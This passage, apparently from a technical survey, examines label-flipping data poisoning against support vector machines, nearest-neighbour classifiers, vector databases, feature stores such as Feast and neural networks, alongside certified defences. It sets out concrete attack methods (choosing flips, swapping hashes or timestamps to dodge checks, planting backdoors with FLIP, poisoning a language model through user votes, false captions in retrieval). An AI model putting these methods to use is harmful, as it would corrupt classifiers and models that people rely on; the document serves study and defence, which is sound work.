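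The 2012 experiments used similar data but only 100 training points, so flipping 20 labels changed 20% of them. The table gives the test error for each way of choosing which labels to flip.

| Data and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest | Farthest | alfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary, linear kernel | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight boundary, radial basis function kernel | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
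| Parabolic boundary, linear kernel | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic boundary, radial basis function kernel | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Random flips barely affected the support vector machines on the data with a straight boundary. A soft margin tolerates scattered errors because wrong labels in different places pull the boundary in different directions, while crafted flips all pull it the same way. An operator who tests a classifier only against random label errors could therefore badly underestimate the damage from a deliberate attack.

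### Results on real data

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues then used five public datasets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice) with between 23 and 124 features. They drew 500 examples from each, tuned C and γ by cross-validation, and measured the error on 500 others. With 20% of the labels flipped, all four crafted attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, about what guessing would give on balanced classes. The three baselines hardly reached 30%. Correlated clusters was generally the strongest attack, though alfa and alfa-tilt matched it on acoustic and ijcnn1. It also took much more computing time.

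Xiao, Xiao and Eckert had instead asked how many labels an attacker must flip to bring the error to 50%. They used ten datasets, each with a balanced test set. Their average results with 200 training examples are as follows.

| Kernel | Random | Nearest | Farthest | alfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| Radial basis function | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

The paper reports that alfa needed fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels. Its figures support this for the radial basis function kernel, where alfa needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. With the linear kernel, alfa was hardly better than farthest-first on average, and farthest-first needed fewer flips on four datasets. An attacker targeting a linear machine might therefore gain little from the optimisation.

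The two papers report different results for farthest-first flipping with the radial basis function kernel. It clearly beat random flipping in the 2012 experiments, but Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found it not very effective and suggested that flips far from a nonlinear boundary may not matter much. The settings could explain the difference, because Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tuned C and γ for each dataset, while the 2012 experiments kept C at 1.

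Some of the 2012 machines also seem to have been inaccurate before the attack. On the covtype dataset, with 100 training examples and the radial basis function kernel, randomly flipping 2.5% of the labels was enough to reach 50% error, so that machine was probably close to guessing already. The low averages in the bottom row therefore overstate how easily an attacker could ruin a good classifier.

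### Why a bounded kernel did not help

The radial basis function kernel never exceeds 1, and earlier theory recommended such bounded kernels for robustness. With an unbounded kernel, an attacker who controls a training example's features can place it very far from the other examples and give it a very large influence on the boundary. A bounded kernel limits the influence of any one example, however extreme its features.

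This protection guards against manipulated features, but a label-flip attacker changes only the labels. Even with a linear kernel, the flipped examples have ordinary features, so the range of the real data already limits each one's influence. The damage comes from many examples that each shift the model moderately in the same direction, and these shifts add up even when each one is limited.

A nonlinear kernel may make a support vector machine more vulnerable to label flips. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that a few well-placed flips can bend a curved boundary locally, while a flat boundary can only shift or rotate as a whole. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert suggest that examples are more sparsely spread in the kernel's high-dimensional space, so each label has more influence. The evidence on real data is mixed. In the 2012 results, the radial basis function kernel was much easier to attack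 than the linear kernel, but random flips also did more damage to it, which again suggests that the machines were weak. With tuned settings, the four crafted attacks behaved similarly against both kernels.

### Why the two attacks favour different labels

In the four-point example, flipping the label at −3 before retraining ruins the classifier, while flipping the label at −1 does limited harm. Flipping a label stored in the trained machine reverses this ranking. This machine keeps only the points at −1 and +1, each with a coefficient of 0.5. Flipping the stored label at −1 makes its term cancel the other one, so f(x) is 0 for every input and the machine can no longer tell the classes apart. The point at −3 is not in the model, so it has no stored label to flip.

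This is because a coefficient measures how much an example matters with its current label. A reserve point has no weight because its label agrees so well with the boundary that training can ignore it. If its label is flipped, the point lies far on the wrong side, and training has to give it weight or change the boundary. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) gives this as the reason the 2011 attack chose examples that were not support vectors. But an example that already lies on the wrong side of the boundary has a high coefficient, and flipping its label may make it agree with the machine and reduce its weight to zero.

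Someone editing a deployed machine would therefore look for large values of αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), while alfa-tilt starts with the examples whose coefficients are zero. Starting with those examples is a useful rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. alfa-cr starts with support vectors and also pushed the error close to 50% on the five real datasets.

An attacker can plan flips in storage with only a copy of the deployed model, but alfa-tilt also requires the training data, because the model doesn't contain the reserve points. Checking that Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ equals zero would catch a single flip in storage. It wouldn't catch false labels used in retraining, because retraining makes the sum zero for whatever labels it receives.

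### What the attacker has to know

All four attacks assume that the attacker knows the training examples, their labels, C and the kernel settings. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues left attacks with less knowledge to future work. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) reused alfa, alfa-tilt and the three baselines to test a defence, and kept the same assumption. They concede that it overestimates the attacker, but defend it as a worst case. That is reasonable for testing a defence, but the error rates above estimate what a very well-informed attacker could achieve, and most real attackers would know less.

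The experiments also assign the same cost to every flip. The 2012 formulation allows a separate cost for each label, but its experiments set them all to 1. In practice, a user of a spam filter can mislabel only the messages that reach their own account. Equal costs also favour attacks on reserve points, which are often the clearest examples of their class. A false "benign" label on a file that 60 antivirus products detect would stand out far more than one on a borderline file. Weerasinghe and colleagues note that human experts can spot flipped labels in image collections, but consider such checks infeasible for high-dimensional data from communication systems.

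The experiments were also limited by their small training sets, which had between 100 and 500 examples. EMBER2024 covers more than 3.2 million files, so flipping 10% of its labels would mean changing about 324,000. An attacker may also have to flip a larger share of the labels in a larger set. With the radial basis function kernel, the average share that alfa had to flip to reach 50% error rose from 8.0% with 100 training examples to 12.6% with 300, though it stayed roughly constant with the linear kernel. Results from 300 examples can't be reliably extrapolated to millions, but the rise gives some reason to doubt that the same percentages would apply to a large malware detector.

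Later work made the attacks simpler or reduced what the attacker has to know. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice and colleagues (2018) chose flips one at a time, each time picking the one that did the most harm on a separate validation set. Choosing 20 flips among 200 examples this way means testing 3,810 candidates, which is manageable. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert had warned against greedy methods that rely only on the current classifier, but measuring each candidate's effect after retraining avoids most of that problem. A greedy search can still miss flips that do damage only in combination.

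An attacker without the real training data can collect similar data, train a substitute model and plan the flips on it, hoping that they also work on the target. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data, describes this approach for poisoning in general. For label flips, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* cites 2017 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a gradient-based attack effective against linear models whose internals the attacker could not see, including support vector machines and logistic regression. This is good evidence that keeping the model secret gives limited protection, but it covers only linear models. In the 2012 experiments, the gap between crafted and random flips was largest with the radial basis function kernel, and it is still unclear how much of that gap would remain for an attacker working from substitute data.

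Demontis, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination*, studied malware detection and found that a support vector machine's reliance on a few support vectors makes it vulnerable to an attacker who can manipulate labels. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes research on spam filters in which changing a small fraction of "spam" labels to "legitimate" significantly reduced detection. If the filter's operator trains it on users' reports, a spammer with ordinary user accounts could attempt this without solving an optimisation problem.

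## Changing labels in nearest-neighbour classifiers and vector databases

An attacker who changes a stored label in a nearest-neighbour classifier can affect predictions immediately, whereas corrupted training labels affect a support vector machine only after the next training run. This is because a nearest-neighbour classifier counts the stored labels as votes when it makes a prediction. Every stored example can vote, so there are no reserve points. Training imposes no condition on the labels, so a defender has no equivalent of the sum Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ to check.

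### Counting the votes

Suppose a malware detector uses k = 5, and of the five stored files nearest to a new file, four are labelled "malicious" and one "benign". Flipping one malicious label moves one vote to "benign", which cuts the margin from three votes to one. Flipping a second gives "benign" a three-to-two majority, which changes the detector's output. Reversing a unanimous vote would take three flips.

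If the winning class has A votes and the runner-up has B, the attacker needs more than (A − B)/2 flips, or exactly that many if the software breaks ties in the runner-up's favour. With more than two classes, the attacker needs the fewest flips by changing winning labels to the runner-up's class, since a flip to any other class narrows the margin by only one vote instead of two.

Flipping a record's label can affect a prediction only if the record is among the k nearest. Each prediction uses k of the n stored records, so the average record votes in a fraction k/n of all predictions. If the 3,238,315 files of EMBER2024 were the store and k were 5, the average label would be used for about one scanned file in 650,000. This does little to protect any particular file, because an attacker who can search the store can find the five records that decide how the detector labels that file, and needs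 to flip at most three of them to change the result.

### Larger k and weighted votes

Reversing a unanimous vote takes (k + 1)/2 flips when k is odd, which is 1 flip for k = 1, 3 for k = 5 and 51 for k = 101. But with a larger k each record also votes in more predictions, which helps an attacker who doesn't care which predictions fail. Suppose there are n new files, and each of the n stored records is among the k nearest for exactly k of them. Flipping m labels changes mk votes, and can reverse at most 2mk/(k + 1) unanimous predictions. This limit rises from m at k = 1 towards 2m as k grows, but with a larger k the attacker can reach it only by concentrating the flips on groups of files that share their neighbours.

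When votes count in inverse proportion to distance, a flip moves the margin by twice the record's weight. In another vote of four to one, one malicious file is at distance 1, and the other three malicious files and the benign one are at distance 4. The weighted vote is 1.75 to 0.25 for malicious. Flipping the nearest label changes it to 1.25 to 0.75 for benign, while flipping the three distant malicious labels produces only a tie at 1 to 1. The weight grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so a new file that exactly matches one stored record gets that record's label. One flip is then enough to misclassify a known file, however large k is.

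### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker can find the best flips against one prediction just by counting the labels of its nearest neighbours. Choosing the m flips that change the most predictions is harder, because the effect of one flip can depend on others. Suppose k = 3 and the same three benign records are the nearest neighbours of 100 new files. Flipping one label changes none of the predictions, but flipping two changes all 100. An attacker who tried flips one at a time would see no benefit from the first and might never try the second.

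Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, study this problem for two classes and an odd k. Given n labelled points, the attacker flips at most m labels so that as many points as possible get a predicted label different from their true one. Their algorithm relies on the fact that a label affects only points nearby, and works in three steps:

1. It divides the points into clusters at random, in such a way that a point rarely ends up in a different cluster from any of its k nearest neighbours. The chance of this is at most ε, a number that the user chooses.
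2. Within each cluster, it tries every combination of flips and records the best one for each number of flips from 1 to m.
3. It goes through the clusters one by one and works out how to divide the m flips among them, using dynamic programming, a method that builds the best overall solution from stored solutions to smaller problems.

Only points separated from some of their neighbours cause a loss, and on average there are at most εn of them. The expected number of misclassified points is therefore within εn of the maximum that any attacker could achieve with m flips. A variant gives the same kind of guarantee for errors on a separate test set.

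The running time is n · 2^(2^O(d + k/ε)), where n is the number of points and d is the number of features. This is linear in n but doubly exponential in d and k/ε, which rules out practical use. With k = 5 and ε = 0.1, the proof allows a cluster to be more than 2⁴⁰⁰ times as wide as the distance from a point to its fifth neighbour. No real dataset is that spread out, so all the points could fall in one cluster, and the algorithm would then have to try every combination.

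The guarantee is also weak for small flip budgets. With a million points and ε = 0.1, the result can fall short of the best attack by 100,000 points. If each record votes in about five predictions, 1,000 flips can spoil at most about 5,000 predictions, so even an attack that spoils none would meet the guarantee. Ihara Centurion and colleagues offer the method as a way to compare how well different classifiers withstand a nearly optimal attack. They show that the problem becomes tractable in principle when k and d are small, but a real attacker would probably use a simpler search without a guarantee.

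### Certificates from the vote

A defender can use the same count to prove that a prediction is safe. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, show that the output stays the same as long as the attacker changes no more than

⌈(A − B + t)/2⌉ − 1

records. Here t is 1 if the rule for breaking ties favours the winning class and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a vote of four to one, the formula gives 1 in either case, which agrees with the two flips needed to reverse it.

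The certificate also covers attackers who add, remove or rewrite whole records. At worst, rewriting a record replaces a vote for the winner with a vote for the runner-up, as a label flip does. For label flips the certificate is exact, since an attacker can always reverse the prediction with one more flip than the certified number.

Jia and colleagues tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier is guaranteed to label correctly after any attack of a given size. They used k = 5,000, a tenth of CIFAR10's training set, and also tested a variant in which every record within a fixed radius votes.

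Bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation, two leading methods in 2022, train many models on parts of the data and have them vote. With 1,000 altered training examples on MNIST, the radius method's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than Deep Partition Aggregation's. An altered example can corrupt several of the voting models, but in the radius method it corrupts only one neighbour's vote. These results come from a 2022 paper that used two small-image benchmarks, and they don't show how the methods would rank today.

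A smaller k gave higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell faster as the attack grew. Better features also raised certified accuracy. With 500 altered examples on CIFAR10, it rose by 43.0% when the classifier compared embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. A likely reason is that good embeddings give each image more neighbours of its own class and so a larger margin. The result assumes that nobody has tampered with CLIP.

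Certifying each prediction separately can overstate the total damage, because the attacker has one budget for all of them. Suppose two inputs get different labels, and three changes could reverse either prediction. A record that votes for one winning label can't also vote for the other, so three changes may not be enough to reverse both. Counting the budget jointly raised the radius method's certified accuracy by 15.1% on MNIST with 1,000 altered examples. Jia and colleagues could not extend this to a fixed k, where adding or removing a record changes which other records are among the k nearest. This problem doesn't arise if the attacker can only flip labels, because flips leave every list of neighbours unchanged.

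### When wrong labels change k

Labels can also affect predictions by influencing the choice of k. Many operators choose k by cross-validation, in which they hold out part of the stored data, predict its labels from the rest, and keep the k with the fewest errors. Wrong labels distort this error count and can lead to a different k, which may change predictions even for inputs with no flipped label nearby. This happens only when the operator next tunes k, so flips before retraining can harm a nearest-neighbour classifier, as can flips in storage.

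Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, account for both effects. They were concerned with labels that past discrimination had made wrong, but like a defender, they asked whether the output would change if up to n stored labels were different. For each candidate k, their method calculates the lowest and highest possible cross-validation error after up to n flips. It rules out any k whose lowest error exceeds another candidate's highest error. If four candidates have error ranges of 0.1–0.2, 0.1–0.3, 0.3–0.4 and 0.3–0.5, only the first two could be chosen. The method then certifies the prediction if the winning label leads by more than 2n votes for every remaining k.

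They applied this to six datasets often used in research on fairness:

| Dataset | Records | Labels that may be wrong | Predictions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary level | 52 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Student performance | 649 | 1 | 60.0% |
| German credit risk | 1,000 | 10 | 48.0% |
| Compas (reoffending risk) | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% |
| Loan default | 30,000 | 50 | 83.2% |
| Adult (earning power) | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% |

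Some predictions that the method can't certify are still robust. On the two smallest datasets, Li and colleagues could also test every possible set of wrong labels, and found that 50.0% and 70.8% of predictions would never change. The method had certified only 33.3% and 60.0%, because its bounds are quick to compute but conservative.

*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) combines a certificate with a search for a counterexample to settle the doubtful cases. The attacker inserts up to n examples instead of flipping labels, so the method tests whether removing up to n examples could change the prediction. For each candidate K, it first takes the K + n nearest examples and removes n votes from the winning class. If the same class still wins for every K, the prediction is safe.

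Otherwise, the method calculates how many of the removals must come from the input's neighbourhood, which rules out most combinations. It then tries the rest, choosing K again each time, until it finds a set of removals that changes the output or runs out of combinations or time. On MNIST, with up to 180 inserted examples, it proved 75% of the predictions safe, found removals that changed 23%, and left 2% undecided. On CIFAR10, with up to 150 inserted examples, it proved 36% safe and found removals that changed 64%. Each CIFAR10 prediction took about nine minutes.

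Li and colleagues call Jia and colleagues' certificate unsound because it treats k as fixed. The criticism is fair if the operator tunes k on data that an attacker may have altered. If the operator fixes k in advance, the certificate is valid, and whether an attacker can overturn a prediction by flipping labels depends only on the vote count.

### Labels and metadata in a vector database

A vector database stores the label in a separate field from the embedding, so flipping a label doesn't change the search results. The vote count therefore works even when the index finds near vectors only approximately. The vote count fails if the program also uses the label to search. For example, when a program retrieves only records labelled benign, flipping a label adds the record to the results or removes it.

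Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, measured an attack on text fields that do affect the search. They studied systems that retrieve captioned images from a database and give them to a language model answering a question. Such a system scores each entry by a weighted sum of the question's similarity to the image and its similarity to the caption. A false caption can therefore move an entry up the results as well as mislead the model that reads it.

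The attack does not alter the image. A language model writes candidate captions that contain the attacker's false claim. The attacker discards those that match the image too poorly and picks the remaining one closest to the expected question. With one false caption per question, the system's answer repeated the attacker's claim in up to 91% of cases on one set of questions and up to 66% on another. Checking that captions matched their images did little to stop the attack, because the attacker had already discarded the poor matches.

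These success rates don't apply to attacks that only flip class labels. Flipping a record's label can't make the record appear in more searches unless the label is part of the text that the database embeds or searches. An attacker who can only flip labels has to rely on records that are already near the queries they want to affect.

### Records that are near many queries

Some records, which researchers call hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of far more queries than average. Hubs arise from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose the records are independent draws from one distribution, and let V be the sum of its variances over all dimensions. The average squared distance is V from a record to the centre and 2V between two records, so two records are typically about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the centre.

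With few dimensions, a vector at the centre of the data is rarely a record's nearest neighbour, because distances vary so much that most records have some neighbour closer than the centre. With many dimensions, distances stay close to their average, so a vector at the centre can be closer to a record than any other record is. Li, Zhou and colleagues prove this for normally distributed data in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) and confirm it in simulations. The centre was almost never the nearest neighbour with 10 dimensions, but could be the nearest neighbour of every point with 1,000. Adding records weakens the effect, because each record is then more likely to have a close neighbour.

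Real embeddings form many clusters by topic, which makes the overall centre less dominant, but the effect persists within clusters. When Li and colleagues divided text embeddings into clusters of about 100, more than 84% of vectors were closer to their cluster's centre than to any stored record by ordinary distance, and more than 74% by cosine distance, which compares only directions.

In their Black-Hole Attack, the attacker divides the stored embeddings into more than 3,000 clusters, calculates the centre of each, and inserts vectors, with harmful content attached, very close to it. The inserted vectors make up 1% of the database, which is about 90,000 records for MS MARCO, a collection of about nine million passages. The table gives the results with exact search, as ranges over three embedding models.

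| Collection | Queries with at least one planted record in the top ten | Average share of the top ten taken by planted records |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.4–94.4% | 68.1–77.0% |
| Natural Questions | 69.9–80.3% | 47.2–57.9% |
| MS MARCO | 46.2–72.1% | 29.6–54.9% |

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if one planted record appears among the ten results. This is reasonable when a person or a language model reads the results, but one vote in ten seldom decides a classification. For a voting classifier, the share of planted records in the top ten is more relevant. On HotpotQA, planted records made up well over half of the ten results on average, which would probably win the vote for most queries.

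The attacker doesn't need to read the whole database. On HotpotQA, embeddings from a tenth of the records were enough for the planted vectors to fill 61.9% of the top-ten results. An attacker with no read access can embed public search queries with the same model and use the centres of those embeddings instead. With this method, the planted vectors filled more than 30% of the top-ten results on 10 of 14 collections. It failed on collections whose queries closely resembled the stored texts.

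The Black-Hole Attack inserts records and doesn't flip labels, but its results suggest that a wrong label on an existing hub would affect many predictions. For example, suppose a hub is among the five nearest neighbours for 2% of queries, and in a tenth of those cases it is on the winning side of a three-to-two vote. Flipping its label would reverse 0.2% of all predictions.

Existing hubs, however, are probably much weaker than planted ones. Li and colleagues found almost no ordinary records near the centres, which is why planted vectors have so little competition there. An attacker who can only edit labels can't place a vector near the centres, and flipping one label still changes the result only when the neighbours' vote is nearly tied.

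A defender can find hubs by running sample searches and counting how often each record appears. Li and colleagues used records from the database as sample searches, then removed every record that appeared more than twice as often as the median retrieved record. On HotpotQA, this cut the planted records' share of the top ten from 77.0% to 7.1%. When the planted records were built from public queries, the share fell only from 93.4% to 91.9%, because their vectors lie near users' queries and far from the sampled records. A defender could also use these counts to choose which existing labels to verify first, especially if the sample searches are real queries.

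## Changing labels on features stored for neural networks

Stored embeddings can be used to train a classifier as well as for nearest-neighbour voting. Many operators run a large pretrained network over each example once, store the embedding, and train a small classifier on the stored embeddings and their labels. The large network is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, so the operator only has to retrain the small classifier when there are new labels. This takes little computing and can be done every night, so a label flipped before retraining can take effect within hours.

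*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) uses this arrangement to learn which answers people find helpful. BERT, a pretrained language network, turns each question and answer into a list of features x, and the predicted score is θ·x. Training adjusts only the weights θ.

### From the store to a changed prediction

Suppose the small classifier is linear and the operator fits it by least squares. Write zᵢ for stored embedding i and, as before, yᵢ for its label of +1 or −1. Training finds the weights w that minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ)² + λ‖w‖², where λ penalises large weights. The solution is

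w = A⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢ zᵢ, with A = Σᵢ zᵢ zᵢᵀ + λI

and the classifier outputs "malicious" for a new embedding z if w·z is positive. The matrix A depends on the embeddings but not on the labels. Flipping yᵢ and retraining therefore changes the score of z by exactly −2yᵢ zᵢᵀA⁻¹z.

For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers and λ is 1. The store holds three common malicious files at (1, 0), three benign files at (−1, 0), and one malicious file from a rare family at (0, 1). Training gives w ≈ (0.86, 0.5). A new file from the rare family, at (−0.2, 1), scores 0.33, so the classifier outputs "malicious". If someone flips the rare file's label before the next retraining, w becomes (0.86, −0.5) and the new file scores −0.67, so the classifier outputs "benign". The six common files keep the same scores. Flipping the label of one common malicious file instead would change none of these outputs, because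 the other five common files also help determine the first weight. In this kind of classifier, a wrong label does the most damage where few other embeddings point in the same direction.

The formula resembles the one for flipping a stored label in a support vector machine, with zᵢᵀA⁻¹z in place of αᵢk(xᵢ, x). Here too the effects of several flips add up, so anyone with the embeddings and labels can calculate how many flips it would take to change a prediction. Logistic regression, another common choice for the small classifier, has no exact formula of this kind because each example's influence depends on the current weights.

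A frozen network also limits the damage. A wrong label can't change any embedding, so correcting it and retraining the small classifier repairs everything. When a network learns its embeddings from the same labels, wrong labels can distort the embeddings too, as Dey and Islam (2026) found in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. They flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 with an attack called FLIP, explained below, which made a network mistake dogs for cats in this test. They then gave each image a suspicion score, the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label. With embeddings from DINOv2, a frozen public network that hadn't seen these labels, a flipped image scored higher than a correctly labelled one in about 97% of random pairs. With embeddings from the network trained on the flipped labels, the figure was about 55%, barely better than chance,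 because training had changed the embeddings so that flipped images no longer stood out from their neighbours. If an operator stores embeddings from such a network and later corrects the labels, the embeddings stay distorted until someone retrains the network and recomputes them.

Flipping stored labels can affect some neural networks without retraining. A tabular foundation model reads a table of labelled examples each time it makes a prediction, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes an attacker relabelling some of the malicious rows in such a model's stored table as benign.

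### Joining features to labels

A feature store usually keeps features apart from labels until a training job needs both. *Point-in-time joins*, a page in the manual of the open-source feature store Feast, explains how Feast combines them. The user supplies a table with one row per event, containing an identifier, a timestamp and a label. In the manual's example, these are a driver's number, a time, and whether a trip succeeded. For each row, Feast looks up the features stored under that identifier and takes the latest values dated at or before the timestamp. It ignores values older than a set limit, which is two hours in the example.

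This lookup doesn't use the label, so someone can attach a label to the wrong features by editing the identifier or the timestamp. If a malware detector identifies files by their hashes, replacing a malicious file's hash with a benign file's hash puts a benign file labelled "malicious" in the training set. Swapping the hashes of a malicious file and a benign one mislabels both without changing the label column, so a check on that column alone would not detect the swap.

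Changing a timestamp works when features vary over time. Suppose a bank records how often each card was used in the past hour. A stolen card shows 2 uses at 14:00 and 40 at 15:00, and the bank labels a payment at 15:10 as fraud. If someone changes the time of that payment to 14:50, the join returns the value from 14:00, and the training set now contains a fraud case that looks like ordinary shopping. If they change it to 17:30 and the store has no values after 15:00, the two-hour limit excludes every stored value and the row has no features.

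Other feature stores use similar joins. Databricks' *Point-in-time feature joins* describes the same rule, in which the join takes the most recent value for an identifier at or before the timestamp. Featureform's *Labels* defines a label that changes over time by its identifier, value and timestamp columns. These edits would probably work against many systems, but the manuals describe only how the joins work, so measuring the harm would require an experiment.

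If two feature rows have the same identifier and event time, Feast by default uses the one created last, even if it was created after the event it is supposed to describe. This is useful for fixing errors, but it also lets anyone who can add feature rows change the historical data used to train the next model. Feast has an option to exclude rows created after the event, but this doesn't help if the attacker can also falsify the recorded creation time.

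Changing a feature can have wider effects than changing a label. According to Feast's *Feature view*, the same feature definitions supply both training sets and the online store. If someone alters a current value at its source, the change can affect live predictions after the next load into the online store, and it can affect the next model once a training job reads the altered value. In the driver example, the label is in the user's own table and goes only into the training set, so altering it has no effect until the model is retrained.

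Feast's newer "label views", which store labels in Feast itself, are an exception. Kathole (2026) introduced them in *ADR-0012*, a design document from April. Submitting a label writes it to both the training store and the online store. A classifier that never reads the label is still unaffected until it is retrained, but a program that checks a stored "is safe" value before showing an answer would act on a flipped value immediately.

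When labellers disagree about training data, Feast lets the operator trust some labellers over others or take a majority vote. The online store always keeps the latest value, so an outvoted labeller can still set the value that a live program reads.

### Who can write labels

More people and programs can usually write labels than can write model files. Feast's *Label view* lists four kinds of label writer: human reviewers, language models that judge answers, automated safety scanners, and teams that import past outcomes in bulk. It says features usually come from one source. A model file often comes from a single training job, while an organisation that needs many human judgments has to collect them from many people. This argument is based on how the work is organised, and the number of writers will differ between organisations.

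Some of those people are strangers to the organisation. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that paid workers labelled through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Anyone could join that anonymous workforce, and a group of dishonest workers could blend in because honest ones also make mistakes. Jha and colleagues use this risk to motivate their attack, but in their experiments they changed the labels directly and did not test whether real workers could do the same.

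Users who rate a system's answers also create labels. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one user with no special access could change a language model's behaviour for everyone. The attacker prompts the model until it happens to give the desired answer, then votes that answer up and others down. Training on these votes made the model repeat invented facts, write less secure code and spread false financial news. Even perfect protection of stored labels would not block these votes, because the attacker adds new labels and never alters existing ones.

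By default, Feast uses the most recent label when several writers disagree, so one late write can override any number of earlier ones. Each record can include the labeller's name, but in Feast's examples that name is an ordinary column in the submitted data. Unless the name is verified separately, someone could submit a false label under a trusted reviewer's name. Feast can also set separate permissions for updating labels and features.

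### Lowering a deep network's accuracy

Flipping labels can make a deep network worse overall, but this takes many flips. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) extended the earlier attacks on support vector machines and other linear models to deep networks with many classes. The method trains a network on the true labels and keeps a running score of how well each class fits each image. It then picks the images with the lowest scores and relabels each with its lowest-scoring class. As in farthest-first flipping, these images tend to lie far from the boundaries between classes.

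The table compares these flips with random ones on CIFAR-10. It gives the highest test accuracy that an ordinary network reached during training.

| Labels flipped | Random flips | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2% | 76.8% |
| 40% | 79.9% | 58.8% |
| 60% | 69.8% | 39.6% |
| 80% | 43.0% | 17.8% |

Choosing which labels to flip helps the attacker, but flipping even 20% means changing 10,000 labels, and the drop in accuracy would be easy to notice. Simple classifiers can lose less accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of the labels in MNIST lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one point at every flip rate from 5% to 20%.

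### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

An attacker with a narrower aim needs far fewer flips. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. To plant one, attackers usually add the trigger to some training images and change their labels. Jha and colleagues showed that changing labels is enough. Their attack, FLIP, works in three steps:

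1. The attacker trains "expert" networks on data with an ordinary backdoor, in which some images contain the trigger, and records how the weights change.
2. The attacker searches for labels that would make training on the original images change the weights in almost the same way. At this stage, a label can be a mixture of classes.
3. The attacker picks the images whose new labels favour a wrong class most strongly, and flips each one to that class.

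The victim then trains on unaltered images, without the trigger. The attacker must still add the trigger to an input after training to use the backdoor.

In the main experiments, the backdoor made CIFAR-10 networks classify trucks as deer. The first trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image, and the second was a small patch in each corner. The table shows the share of trucks with a trigger that the networks classified as deer.

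| Labels flipped | ResNet-32, wave | ResNet-32, corners | ResNet-18, wave | VGG-19, wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (0.3%) | 12.4% | 28.4% | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 54.9% | 95.3% | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 99.6% | 49.0% | 21.4% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 99.5% | 81.2% | 48.0% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 82.4% | 69.5% |

With the wave trigger and 1,000 flips, the ResNet-32's accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.4% to 90.7%. Results varied a lot with the trigger and the network. With a trigger that changed just three pixels, the attack succeeded only 29.9% of the time, even with 1,500 flips. Picking trucks at random and labelling them "deer" took about ten times as many flips as choosing the right images.

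Dey and Islam repeated the experiment in 2026. With the wave trigger and 1,500 flips, they measured a success rate of 99.7%, very close to the original. Success rates for three other pairs of classes ranged from 94.4% to 99.4%. With a patch in only one corner, the attack succeeded 32.4% of the time. The original paper reported 99.9%, but its trigger had patches in all four corners, so the two results are not directly comparable.

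In the test most relevant to stored embeddings, Jha and colleagues trained only the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer on the flipped labels, which is equivalent to training a small classifier on frozen embeddings. With 1,500 flips, the backdoor worked 40% of the time. They had designed the flips for a small ResNet trained from scratch, so an attacker who knew the frozen network might do better.

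Freezing the network may also give some protection. If adding the trigger moves an input's embedding by d, the score of a linear classifier with weights w changes by w·d. Because the network is frozen, wrong labels can change w but not d. If d is small, the attacker would need very large weights to exploit the trigger. How often this protects real systems remains to be measured.

FLIP is also difficult for an ordinary paid annotator to carry out, because the chosen images are spread across the whole training set and one worker sees only a share of it. However, the attack weakened only gradually when the attacker knew fewer of the training images, and it didn't require knowing the exact network. Flips designed for the ResNet-32 succeeded 98% of the time on a ResNet-18, more often than flips designed for the ResNet-18 itself.

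Automated labelling gives the attacker more control. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher", which can assign each image a probability for every class. An ordinary backdoor worked 99.9% of the time in the teacher but only 0.2% of the time in the student. When Jha and colleagues used a version of FLIP to design the teacher's outputs, the backdoor did reach the student. This version also reduced ordinary accuracy less than the version limited to whole labels.

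### Making a network miss one class

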